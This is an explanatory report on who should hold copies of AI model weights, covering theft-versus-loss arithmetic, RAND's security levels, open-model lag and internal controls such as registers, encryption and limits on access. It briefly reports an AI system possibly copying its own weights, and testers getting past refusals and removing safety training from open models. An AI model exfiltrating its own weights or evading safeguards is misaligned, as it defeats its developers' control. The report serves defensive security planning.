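# Who should hold copies of AI model weights, from training to retirement

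## What model weights are and what a copy lets its holder do

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Together with the code that runs it, they make up the trained model. They are stored as an ordinary file, often a very large one. Producing that file for a leading system costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Copying it costs almost nothing, and anyone with a copy, the code and suitable machines can run the model without the developer's involvement.

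Several kinds of organisation have reasons to want a copy. A hospital may want to run the model on its own machines so that patient records never leave the building, and an auditor may want to inspect the model directly instead of relying on the developer's claims. Cloud companies own many of the computers that run models. In each case, someone may steal the copy, alter it or pass it on, and the developer will have no sure way of stopping them.

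### From training run to file

Nearly all current general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections. A weight is the strength of one connection. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the US research organisation RAND, also counts biases (offsets that training learns in the same way) as weights, as does most everyday usage. During training, the network predicts something, such as the next word in a text. An algorithm then measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, and no engineer chooses the resulting numbers.

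Pre-training, the first and most expensive round of training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model. Fine-tuning then continues training on a smaller, more selective dataset, such as radiological images or examples of how to answer and when to refuse. It changes the numbers in the file but not the file's format. When a developer trains a model to refuse harmful requests, that training is therefore stored in the weights, where someone else's fine-tuning can overwrite it. The filters that screen requests and answers are separate programs that run alongside the model, so a person who takes only the weights does not get them.

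During training, the developer saves snapshots of the weights, called checkpoints, to recover from hardware failures and to compare versions. Each checkpoint is a working model. One from the last days of a run can be almost as capable as the finished product, and one saved before safety training won't have the refusals that training adds. A rule that covers only the model as sold leaves out these checkpoints, which are among the most important files to control.

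The size of the file follows from two numbers:

size in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes (TB) at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter. Developers can shrink the file by storing each number less precisely, which is called quantisation and loses some accuracy. At 4 bits per parameter, the same model fills 0.5 TB. A checkpoint from which training can resume is larger than the weights alone, because it also holds the training algorithm's running records. The widely used Adam algorithm keeps two such numbers per parameter, which add another 8 TB if each is stored at 32 bits.

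The formula gives nearly the correct size for a real model. OpenAI's *gpt-oss model card* of August 2025 describes a downloadable model with 116.83 billion parameters. OpenAI compressed about 114.71 billion of them to 4.25 bits each, which makes 60.9 gigabytes (GB). If the other 2.12 billion take 16 bits each, they add 4.2 GB. The total is about 65.2 GB, or 60.7 in the binary units (GiB) that the card uses, and the card lists the checkpoint size as 60.8 GiB. The download page, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b*, states that the model runs on a single processor with 80 GB of memory.

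RAND considers the size of frontier models, the most capable of their time, an advantage for defenders because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than the theft of a document. This advantage is limited, since storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts a model's size by three quarters, and half a terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive.

### Four positions towards a model

What a party can do with a model depends on where the file is, who can decrypt it and who controls the machine that runs it.

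| Position | Run | Inspect | Alter | Redistribute | Powers left to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | Yes | No | Only through a fine-tuning service, if the developer sells one | No | Monitor, update safeguards, revoke access, withdraw the model |
| White-box access on the developer's premises | Yes | Yes | Yes, on the developer's machines | No | The same, plus direct supervision |
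| Encrypted copy without the key | No | No | No | Only as an unreadable file | Withhold or destroy the key |
| Usable copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Contract and legal action |

With hosted access, the user's request goes to a machine the developer controls, and only the answer comes back. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, write that this lets the developer monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, improve the safeguards, cut off a user, or discontinue the model. Users can still imitate or analyze the model through its outputs, though neither method gives them the full set of weights. A user who collects enough answers can train another model to imitate them, which is called distillation. Some interfaces also return probabilities along with the text, and Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models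 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, point out that an analyst can use these to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture.

White-box access concerns what a party can see and change in a model, but the term is used inconsistently. Charnock and colleagues use it for full access to a model's internals, including its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and the ability to fine-tune it. They also describe interfaces that permit part of this work without giving the evaluator the parameters. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses the term to mean possession of the weights and checkpoints. A contract that promises white-box access should therefore state whether the evaluator receives a copy of the weights. An evaluator on the developer's premises doesn't need one, and works in a supervised room on an account that expires,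 in a session the developer can end. The evaluator might still find a way to take the weights out, and Charnock and colleagues expect this risk to grow with the depth of access unless safeguards are strengthened to match.

A party with an encrypted copy of the weights but no key cannot use the model. A storage company or an escrow agent (a third party that keeps a deposit and releases it only on agreed conditions) can be in this position for years. The key is short enough to write on a slip of paper, and if it leaks, anyone who obtains it can use any copy of the encrypted file they have. The developer can make every encrypted copy useless by destroying the key and all its backups. This is the only position in which a developer can disable a file stored on someone else's disks. Encryption protects the weights in this way only while the model is idle. To run the model, a machine must decrypt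 the weights, and whoever controls that machine may be able to read them from its memory unless the hardware prevents this, as confidential computing is designed to do.

The holder of a usable copy needs little else to run the model. RAND lists computing power and knowledge of the model's architecture, and adds that the structure of the weights may reveal the architecture. Running a model costs far less than training one. In 2024 RAND put the cost of running one at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one), compared with a reported $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4. The holder can also fine-tune the model, merge it with others, connect it to software tools and give the result away, all without the developer's knowledge. Removing the safety training is cheap too. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed it from Meta's 70-billion-parameter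 Llama 2-Chat for less than $200 of computing.

Honest users also want this independence. NTIA, the US telecommunications agency, noted in its 2024 report on widely available weights that a local copy lets a health-care or finance company use a model without sharing data with the model's developer. Because local use doesn't require sharing data with the developer, it also limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

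### Why a handover is hard to undo

Every power on Toh and Jain's list depends on the model running on a machine that the developer controls. Once it runs elsewhere, the holder can decline safety updates and keep using the model after receiving a notice of revocation. The developer could build a licence check into the accompanying software, but the holder can run the same weights with other code.

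Asking for the file back does not ensure that every copy is gone. Copying leaves the original intact, so a customer who deletes one copy may still have others, including backups that its own staff may have forgotten. A scan for the exact file will also miss fine-tuned or quantised versions, because their contents differ from the original. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, argue that because people can share a downloadable model worldwide, one careless decision anywhere creates risks everywhere indefinitely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise treats the international spread of risk after a release as irreversible.

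These problems are less serious with some recipients than with others. A named customer with audited machines and a penalty clause in its contract has good reason to delete the file when asked, and probably would. Even then, the developer can't be as certain that the model is out of use as it was when it could switch the model off itself. The law is also easier to enforce against some holders. A model that fits on one processor can run unnoticed, but NTIA notes that very large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where there is an operator to receive a take-down request.

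By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights up to December 2025. These findings are consistent if leaks of copies that somebody had handed out are counted separately from break-ins. Neither count would include undetected thefts.

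### The parties and the stages of a model's life

The developer trains the model and holds the first copy. A cloud provider rents out machines for training or for serving users, and may store weights it has no right to use. A deployer builds a product, such as a shop's customer-service chatbot, on a model that is often somebody else's. An auditor tests the model independently of the developer. Customers pay to use the model, through an interface or on their own hardware, and the public gets either an interface or, with an open-weight model, the weights themselves. Governments are harder to place because the same state may test, regulate and buy a model.

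*AI Forensics* outlines how access to a model is usually divided. The model's owner has the weights and the training data. A company that deploys a third party's model has the logs, prompts and settings, but not the weights. An outside regulator who arrives after an incident starts with only inputs and outputs. Most current third-party evaluators can also only query the model and read its answers, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The same organisation can have different access to different models, so a decision about copies has to specify both the party and its relationship to the model.

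The custody of weights can be divided into training, testing, transfer between sites, cloud service, installation at a customer, publication and retirement, though few models pass through all of these stages. This division suits custody better than the *International AI Safety Report*'s six steps of development, which run from collecting data to monitoring after launch, because the weights file does not exist before training and can outlive the product. RAND lists five settings in which weights need protection: training, research, internal use, a public interface and on-premises deployment. A separate organisation runs the model independently only in on-premises deployment. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "release" for both downloadable weights and access through an interface, so a released model may never have left machines under the developer's control.

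### RAND's five security levels

How well a holder protects its copy matters as much as who the holder is, and the usual standard for measuring that protection comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*. RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government, identified 38 ways an attacker might get at the weights, and estimated which attackers could use each one. It then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the attacker a system should withstand. The descriptions of attackers below are also RAND's, and Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint them unchanged in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*.

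| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access |
| SL4 | Leading state-level institutions in their standard operations | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
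| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion |

Insiders enter the scale only at SL3, so the SL2 benchmark does not account for a dishonest employee. RAND's wording also becomes weaker at the higher levels. A system at SL1 can "likely" thwart amateurs, whereas a system at SL5 need only be one that could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority state operations. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed sharply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The upper levels are best read as informed judgement, and RAND offers its lists of measures as benchmarks rather than a complete standard.

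RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024, but *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out a draft standard for it. Laboratories do not publish their levels. In a May 2025 talk, *Security*, Thiergart guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards a solid SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some well below. This is one specialist's impression, and it is more than a year old. A level describes the system around a copy, so the same weights can be at SL3 in the developer's data centre and at SL1 on a customer's server.

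## Weighing one more copy against the risk of theft

Every additional holder of the weights gives thieves one more place to try. Whoever decides on a request for a copy can set it out as a comparison:

benefit of the copy per year > increase in the yearly chance of theft × security value + yearly cost of guarding the copy

Security value is the harm or loss that would follow if an unauthorised party obtained the weights on a given date. The benefit of another copy is what the holder can do with a usable copy that it couldn't do with hosted access, a supervised visit or an encrypted file without its key. If one of these alternatives would work almost as well, the benefit is small, and the decision-maker can refuse the request without estimating probabilities.

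The right-hand side is harder to estimate because no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed up to December 2025, so we have no record on which to base a site's risk. The probabilities and dollar values in the worked examples below are therefore illustrative.

### What a theft would cost

Security value has three parts, and different things limit each of them.

The first part is the developer's commercial lead. A rival with the weights can offer a similar service without paying for the training. It may also learn some of the methods used to build the model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that learns these methods also saves on its own later training runs. The developer loses less of its lead where courts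 would stop a company from selling a recognisable stolen model, and where customers already have a cheap alternative.

The second part is misuse without safeguards. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). None of these safeguards would stop a thief for long. The harm is smaller when the stolen model adds little to the tools criminals already have, and when much of the work happens away from a computer. An article on the Japanese technology site @IT about an analysis by the research firm RedMonk mentions the argument that building a biological or nuclear weapon involves far higher practical barriers than attacking software (*企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*).

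The third part is the help a stolen copy gives a rival state, which may use the model for espionage, weapons or its own AI research and never reveal that it has it. For *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked priorities for AI security, and they put a national strategy to deter state theft and sabotage first in importance. Some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for companies that could profit from its recommendations, though a national deterrence strategy is not obviously something those companies could sell.

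All three parts depend on the computing power the thief can get. Even at 4 bits per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs at least seven processors with 80 GB of memory each, and more for its intermediate results. RedMonk considers Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, impractical to run locally. A thief can rent machines, though, and one attack doesn't need them for long. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, calculated the cost of attempts at a simulated network intrusion. A run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 at list prices with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai). Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight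 AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 each.

The need for computing power is therefore a weak barrier to a criminal with a few targets. It matters much more to a company that wants to serve millions of customers, or to a state that wants to run thousands of copies at once. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes tighter US rules on renting processors to Chinese firms and cites a Reuters report that Zhipu had delayed releases because it lacked processors. A developer with that shortage would gain a great deal from stolen weights, because someone else has already done the training, but it would also have fewer processors to run them on.

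A developer bears only part of the loss when its model weights are stolen. It loses sales, but others bear the cost if the stolen model is used in a cyberattack on a hospital. Gekker and colleagues call for public investment in protections that individual companies cannot justify commercially. A developer that counts only its own losses will likewise undervalue security and approve too many copies.

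### The chance of theft and the chance of loss

Let pᵢ be the chance that a thief obtains the copy at site i within a year. The site then gets through the year safely with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the sites are independent, the chance that all of them do so is the product of these terms, and the chance of at least one theft is what remains:

P(at least one theft) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Extra copies also protect against fire, hardware failure and mistaken deletion. If each copy has a chance q of being lost in a year, and the losses are independent, the developer loses the model only when all k copies fail:

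P(loss of all k copies) = qᵏ

With illustrative values of p = q = 1% a year, the two risks move in opposite directions:

| Usable copies | Chance of losing all of them | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 2.97% |

Going from one copy to three cuts the chance of loss by a factor of 10,000 and roughly triples the chance of theft. The second copy provides nearly all of the protection. The third removes less than 0.01 percentage points of loss risk and adds 0.98 points of theft risk.

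Whether the second copy is worthwhile depends on how much loss and theft would each cost. Suppose, for illustration, that retraining a lost model costs $300 million and a theft costs $1 billion. An unencrypted second copy saves about $3 million a year in expected retraining but adds $9.9 million in expected theft, so it isn't worth keeping. An encrypted backup with its key at another site is far better. If a thief has a 1% chance of getting the file and an independent 1% chance of getting the key, the chance of getting both is 0.01%, which adds only $100,000 a year in expected theft. The backup is useless if the key is lost, but if the chance of that is 1%, it still saves about $2.9 million a year.

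### Shared keys, staff and suppliers

Few sites are really independent. The same administrator may have access to all of them, or one key may decrypt every copy. Sites that use the same backup software, or processors from the same supplier, also share any flaws in those products.

The loss formula greatly understates the risk when a single event can destroy every copy. Suppose three copies each have a 1% yearly chance of loss, and 0.1 percentage points of that come from an event that hits all of them, such as a faulty deletion command. The chance of losing all three is then just over 0.1%, about a thousand times the figure in the table. Even ten copies would barely reduce it, because the same command would delete them all. Only a copy the command couldn't reach would help, perhaps one on a disconnected disk kept by different staff.

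With theft, by contrast, a shared cause slightly lowers the chance of at least one incident. If three sites each have a 1% risk of theft, and the same cause accounts for 0.1 points of each site's risk, the chance of at least one theft falls from 2.97% to 2.78%, because some thefts now happen together instead of in separate years. The sum of the individual risks, here 3%, is an upper limit whether or not the sites are independent. That limit is reassuring only if 1% is right for every site, and adding a site can raise the risk at the others. Giving the new site's staff the common key, for example, raises the risk for every encrypted copy the key can open, including copies in buildings they never enter. An estimate for a new copy should therefore start with a list of the keys, accounts, suppliers and people it would share with existing copies, then revise the risk at the old sites as well as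 setting one for the new site.

### Pricing a sixth site

Suppose five sites hold usable copies, each with an illustrative 1% yearly risk of theft, and a sixth site, with weaker protection and a 3% risk, asks for a copy. The yearly risk of at least one theft from the five sites is 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%. Adding the sixth site raises it to 1 − 0.99⁵ × 0.97, or 7.75%. The increase of 2.85 points equals the new site's 3% risk multiplied by the 95.1% chance that nobody steals from the other five.

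At a security value of $1 billion, the sixth copy adds an expected loss of $28.5 million a year. If the site is a customer whose use of a local copy is worth $10 million a year, the developer should refuse the request as it stands. It could instead ask the customer to reduce the site's risk from 3% to 1%. That would cut the expected loss by $19 million a year, to $9.5 million, but leave only $0.5 million of the benefit to pay for the better protection. A shorter loan might work better, since a copy kept for one month instead of a year adds an expected loss of about $2.4 million, provided that the customer then deletes it.

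The decision-maker needs to know whether the risk of theft is below the break-even level, not its exact probability. Dividing the benefit by the security value and by 95.1% gives that level, here about 1.05% a year. It is easier to judge whether a site's risk is plausibly below 1% than to defend an estimate of exactly 3%. If the specialists disagree about whether the site's risk is below the break-even level, the case for the copy is weak.

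Shared weaknesses can change the result more than the new site's own risk does. If connecting the sixth site raises the risk at each of the other five from 1% to 1.5%, the total risk of theft reaches 10.1%, and adding the site raises the expected loss by about $52 million instead of $28.5 million. Thieves also choose their targets, and a state that has failed at five well-protected sites will try the sixth. An estimate based on how often anyone attacked the site before it held the weights will therefore be too low.

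The calculation can be misleading because it counts only the first theft, so a new copy's expected harm looks smaller when the existing copies are badly protected. With a 50% chance of a theft elsewhere, the sixth copy's expected harm would fall by about half. This makes sense if the first thief would publish the weights, but not if the first thief is a state that keeps them secret and the second is a criminal group, because the second theft then causes harm of its own. In that case it is safer to multiply each site's risk of theft by the harm its most likely thief would do, and add up the results.

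### How security value changes with time

A $1 billion security value will not last, because a thief has less reason to steal a protected model once an open-weight model matches it. How quickly this happens depends on the lag between the best closed and open-weight models, which several groups estimated in 2026.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used an index that the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) used a similar index for cyber skills. AISI used its own cyber tests. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores on a general index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

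| Estimate | Skills compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edwards and Emberson | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI | Cyber | Open models released up to June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | Cyber | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | General | 3 December 2026 | 93 days for the leading open model, 177 for the leading US one |

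Part of the spread comes from the definition of catching up. Edwards and Emberson recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This test is lenient. Requiring the open model's estimated score to be higher lengthens the lag from four months to six. The stricter figure is the better one for security decisions, because underestimating the lag means relaxing protection too early.

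The measured lag also depends on the date. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, though the model had not changed. Until someone releases a better open model, the lag grows by a day every day, so measuring it on a release date gives a lower figure than averaging it over the whole period.

It is unclear whether the lag is growing. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the lag has narrowed on its cyber tests. On Epoch AI's general index, it widened slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. Tom's Hardware gives a forecast that the lag of Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, could grow to nine months as processors become harder to rent and closed developers get better at blocking distillation.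 Raschka's December figure for the leading open model is three months.

The effect on the sixth site is large. Suppose, for illustration, that $900 million of the security value depends on the model's lead over open ones and falls evenly to zero in the six months after release, while the other $100 million remains. A copy held at the site for the whole first year then adds an expected loss of about $9.3 million instead of $28.5 million, and the $10 million customer is just worth supplying, before the cost of guarding the copy. If the lead lasts nine months, the expected loss is about $12.5 million and the customer is no longer worth supplying. If the lead lasts six months, waiting six months before the handover cuts the expected loss to about $2.9 million for a year. When a customer can wait, a delay may cost less than any improvement in security.

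For misuse, the lag before open models catch up also determines how much preparation time defenders lose to a theft. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare before the same capability might become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic used this time when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to build sophisticated cyberattacks from start to finish, only to selected defenders. Those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026). If an open model will match such a system six months after its announcement, defenders lose six months if the weights are stolen on the first day, and one or two if they are stolen in the fifth month.

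Security value can also rise. Bengio and colleagues observe that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. A thief can apply later techniques to older weights, so a model that seemed harmless when it was stolen may become more capable. Each copy's scheduled review should therefore allow for the estimate to go up as well as down.

### Whether a matched model is still worth stealing

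Some argue that a closed model is hardly worth guarding if an open model can do everything it can. For some uses, the evidence supports this. Open models already offer attackers considerable help with few restrictions. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. They work for a competitor of Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.3, but AISI found something similar with earlier open models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, AISI got past the refusal by asking a few more times. A criminal who can download such a model gains little by stealing a closed one of the same ability.

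The commercial part of security value may fall faster than the lag suggests, because many customers don't need the best model. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. According to @IT, RedMonk considers practical usefulness more important than raw capability. It takes the leading closed models of November 2025 as one marker of "good enough" and thinks open models had reached that level by April 2026, or July at the latest.

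A match on an overall index can hide large differences between skills. GLM-5.2 performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. On AISI's simulated network attack, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short-task results because there are fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked cyber skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed US models.

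GLM-5.3 has since narrowed this difference. AISI had warned that its results could not be used to predict whether open models would match the jump in ability that came with Mythos Preview in April 2026. By the end of September, Fasano and colleagues were describing GLM-5.3 as similar to Mythos Preview in its ability to build complete cyberattacks. But the two may not be similar in other dangerous skills. AISI states that its cyber results support no conclusions about other capabilities, so they are no reason to relax protection against biological misuse. Public benchmarks also tend to overstate the ability of open models. Edwards and Emberson find that these models do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

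The argument is weakest for models that the developer has not released. Every estimate in the table starts from a public closed model, and both Raschka and Edwards and Emberson point out that laboratories may have stronger private ones. If a developer finishes a model three months before releasing it and open models catch up six months after the release, a thief who takes the weights as soon as they are finished has a nine-month lead. If the model is never released, the lead can't be calculated this way because there is no release date to count from.

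A rival laboratory could use that lead to build its next model, with the stolen one writing code, running experiments and producing training data. Closed developers now try to prevent distillation, partly by hiding the reasoning a model generates before its answer. A laboratory with the weights can read all that reasoning and collect as many answers as its processors allow. As these defences improve, customers learn less from hosted access, and a stolen copy becomes more valuable by comparison. Bengio and colleagues think it plausible that progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030 if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A few months' access to an unreleased model could then be worth more than the model's sales, although this is hard to quantify.

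Before lowering a model's security value, the developer should therefore be able to name an open model that matches it in each dangerous skill, on tests that the open model's makers have not seen. The developer should also check whether the weights would reveal methods it still uses in newer models, which can be the case long after the old model's answers have become ordinary.

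## Copies inside the developer during training and internal use

Theft of a model's weights would usually do the most damage in the months before release, when the developer normally has the only copies. There can still be dozens, because the training software saves new ones day and night and research teams make more for their own experiments.

### Where the copies come from

Many of the copies are checkpoints. The training software saves one every few hours, and engineers sometimes return to an earlier one when training becomes unstable. The developer also keeps backups at another site.

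Research teams fine-tune checkpoints into variants, some of them more dangerous than the eventual product. Under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to comply with the EU's AI Act, teams that test the most advanced models for serious risks should, where appropriate, have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. That version shows what the model can really do, but a thief who took it would have no safety training to remove. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an unofficial web edition from a non-profit organisation, reproduces the Code's rules for these models.

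Evaluation servers hold further copies for testing. Internal-use servers let staff write code and run experiments with the new model before customers can. An engineer tracking down a loading error may put a compressed version on a workstation and forget about it. *Picking AI's Brain*, the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary of RAND's 2024 report, lists unmonitored extra copies among the ways to gain access to the weights.

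These copies differ greatly in size. For a model with one trillion parameters, the 16-bit weights alone take 2 TB. In one common set-up, the full training state also includes a 32-bit version of the weights, to which the algorithm applies its small corrections, and the Adam algorithm's records:

full training state = 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 bytes per parameter

The same model then takes 14 TB. The illustrative inventory below shows the last day of a 12-week run that saves a checkpoint every four hours and keeps the six most recent, plus one from each week.

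| Kind of copy | Copies | Size of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery checkpoints from the last day | 6 | 14 TB | 84 TB |
| Weekly milestone checkpoints | 12 | 14 TB | 168 TB |
| Backups at another site | 2 | 14 TB | 28 TB |
| Research variants | 20 | 2 TB | 40 TB |
| Evaluation servers | 4 | 2 TB | 8 TB |
| Internal-use servers | 10 | 2 TB | 20 TB |
| Staff workstations (4-bit versions) | 3 | 0.5 TB | 1.5 TB |
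| All | 57 | | 349.5 TB |

The 20 full-state files take up 80% of the storage, while the workstations account for 0.4%. Someone who uses the storage bill to look for copies will find the full-state files and probably miss the workstations. A thief doesn't need the larger files, and one who reaches a full-state checkpoint needs to take only 2 of its 14 TB.

If servers of the same kind share one storage system, the 57 copies are in eight places: the training store, the backup site, the research store, the evaluation servers, the internal-use servers and the three workstations. Copies protected by the same login and key are likely to be stolen together, so the eighteenth checkpoint in the training store adds much less risk of theft than the first copy on a workstation.

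During the training run, the processors also hold the weights in memory. The full state fills the memory of at least 175 80 GB processors, so a large cluster may hold many complete copies at once. These copies disappear when the machines lose power, and the developer can record the whole cluster as a single entry.

### Recording the copies and bringing them together

The developer should start its copy register before the first checkpoint exists. The Code requires a secure internal registry of all devices and locations where the developer stores the parameters. RAND's more general *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is narrower on this point. Its table of controls for weights lists a central inventory of models in production, so a developer that followed the table exactly could leave out every checkpoint and research variant in the example.

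A useful register entry gives the model and training step, the kind of file, its location, which key opens it, the person responsible, the purpose and the deletion date. It should also state whether the copy has had safety training and which earlier copy it came from. To detect tampering, RAND's table recommends hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from a file's contents. Hashes also help find stray duplicates but not altered versions, so the register needs to record each copy's origin.

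If researchers have to fill in a form for every experiment, they will lose time and eventually stop doing it. Instead, the developer can set up the command that saves a checkpoint to write the register entry automatically and block any save that has no owner or deletion date. The developer also needs a way to find copies that people make with other tools. The Code calls for alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage, and a regular scan for very large files would find others. The register needs protection too, since it would show a thief where the copies are.

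Next, the developer moves the copies into as few storage systems as it can. RAND considers this critical even at SL2, because many other controls depend on it. Its SL2 benchmark confines weights to servers, which rules out the copies on the three workstations in the example. SL3 adds central, restricted management of the storage and dedicated devices for the weights. The developer can still keep an encrypted backup elsewhere, with its key at a different site.

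Keeping the weights at a central site slows researchers down. They can no longer test ideas on their own desktop machines, and staff at other offices have to work over a remote connection. A developer can solve much of this problem by running researchers' code where the weights are stored and sending back only the results. For routine debugging, a small model with the same structure is often good enough, and losing a copy of it would do little harm.

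### Limiting who can read the weights

A developer can let hundreds of researchers prompt, test and even fine-tune a model through a controlled interface while allowing only a few administrators to copy the weights. Under RAND's SL3 benchmark, authorised users work only through an interface of this kind, with simple functions and as little outside code as possible. Under the Code, the developer authorises only the people and software that need access, enforces this with multi-factor authentication, and checks the list at least every six months. It also reviews any software that has access to the weights, limits how fast an interface can output data, and runs background checks on people who could gain access to unreleased weights.

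The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have read access to the weights. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls drastically, for instance to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary. Suppose each person with access has an independent 0.1% chance a year of leaking the weights, deliberately or by mistake. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 2% with 20 people and about 39% with 500. The real rate is unknown, but at any plausible rate it is hard to justify giving several hundred people read access if most of them could do their work through an interface.

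Hiring loyal people only partly reduces insider risk. RAND points out that a recruiter for a foreign state can pretend to work for anyone and can choose a story that suits the employee's convictions. For example, someone who thinks the company is too secretive may believe they are helping a campaign for openness. RAND also attributes a large part of insider risk to people with no bad intentions who make mistakes or handle their passwords carelessly. The Code also counts the model itself as a possible insider, since an AI system with access to internal tools might copy its own weights.

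The restriction is hardest on researchers who study a model's internal computations. They often write new code that has to run close to the weights, and each new tool has to wait for a security review. The developer can shorten the wait by approving a library of common operations in advance. Researchers can also develop a method on an open-weight model and submit only the finished code to run on the protected one. If a project does need the weights file itself, permission should cover only that project and expire when it ends.

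### Encrypting the files and looking after the keys

The Code calls for encrypting the weights in storage and transport with at least 256-bit security, and for keeping the keys on a Trusted Platform Module, a chip that protects them. Machines should decrypt the weights only for legitimate use, and only into memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. This rule matters for research because a program that writes a decrypted temporary file to disk creates an unregistered copy.

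The Code also includes confidential computing "as appropriate", which protects the weights while a processor is using them. RAND's 2024 benchmarks first include it at SL4, so a developer aiming for SL3 can meet RAND's benchmark without it. But a developer that has signed the Code and doesn't use confidential computing should be able to explain why it isn't appropriate.

Encryption takes little computing time on modern processors. A failure of the service that issues the keys costs more, because a training run can't restart without them. At an illustrative $2 per processor-hour, a cluster of 20,000 processors costs $40,000 for every hour it stands idle. A second key service reduces this risk, as does letting a running job keep its key until it finishes. Different people should manage the keys and the storage, because one dishonest administrator with access to both could copy the weights and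 decrypt them.

Each checkpoint should have its own encryption key. If one key decrypts them all, the developer can't retire an old checkpoint by destroying the key without also losing the current model.

### Setting retention periods

The security measures in the Code's Appendix 4 include no retention periods, so the developer has to choose them. The schedule below is illustrative and continues the earlier example.

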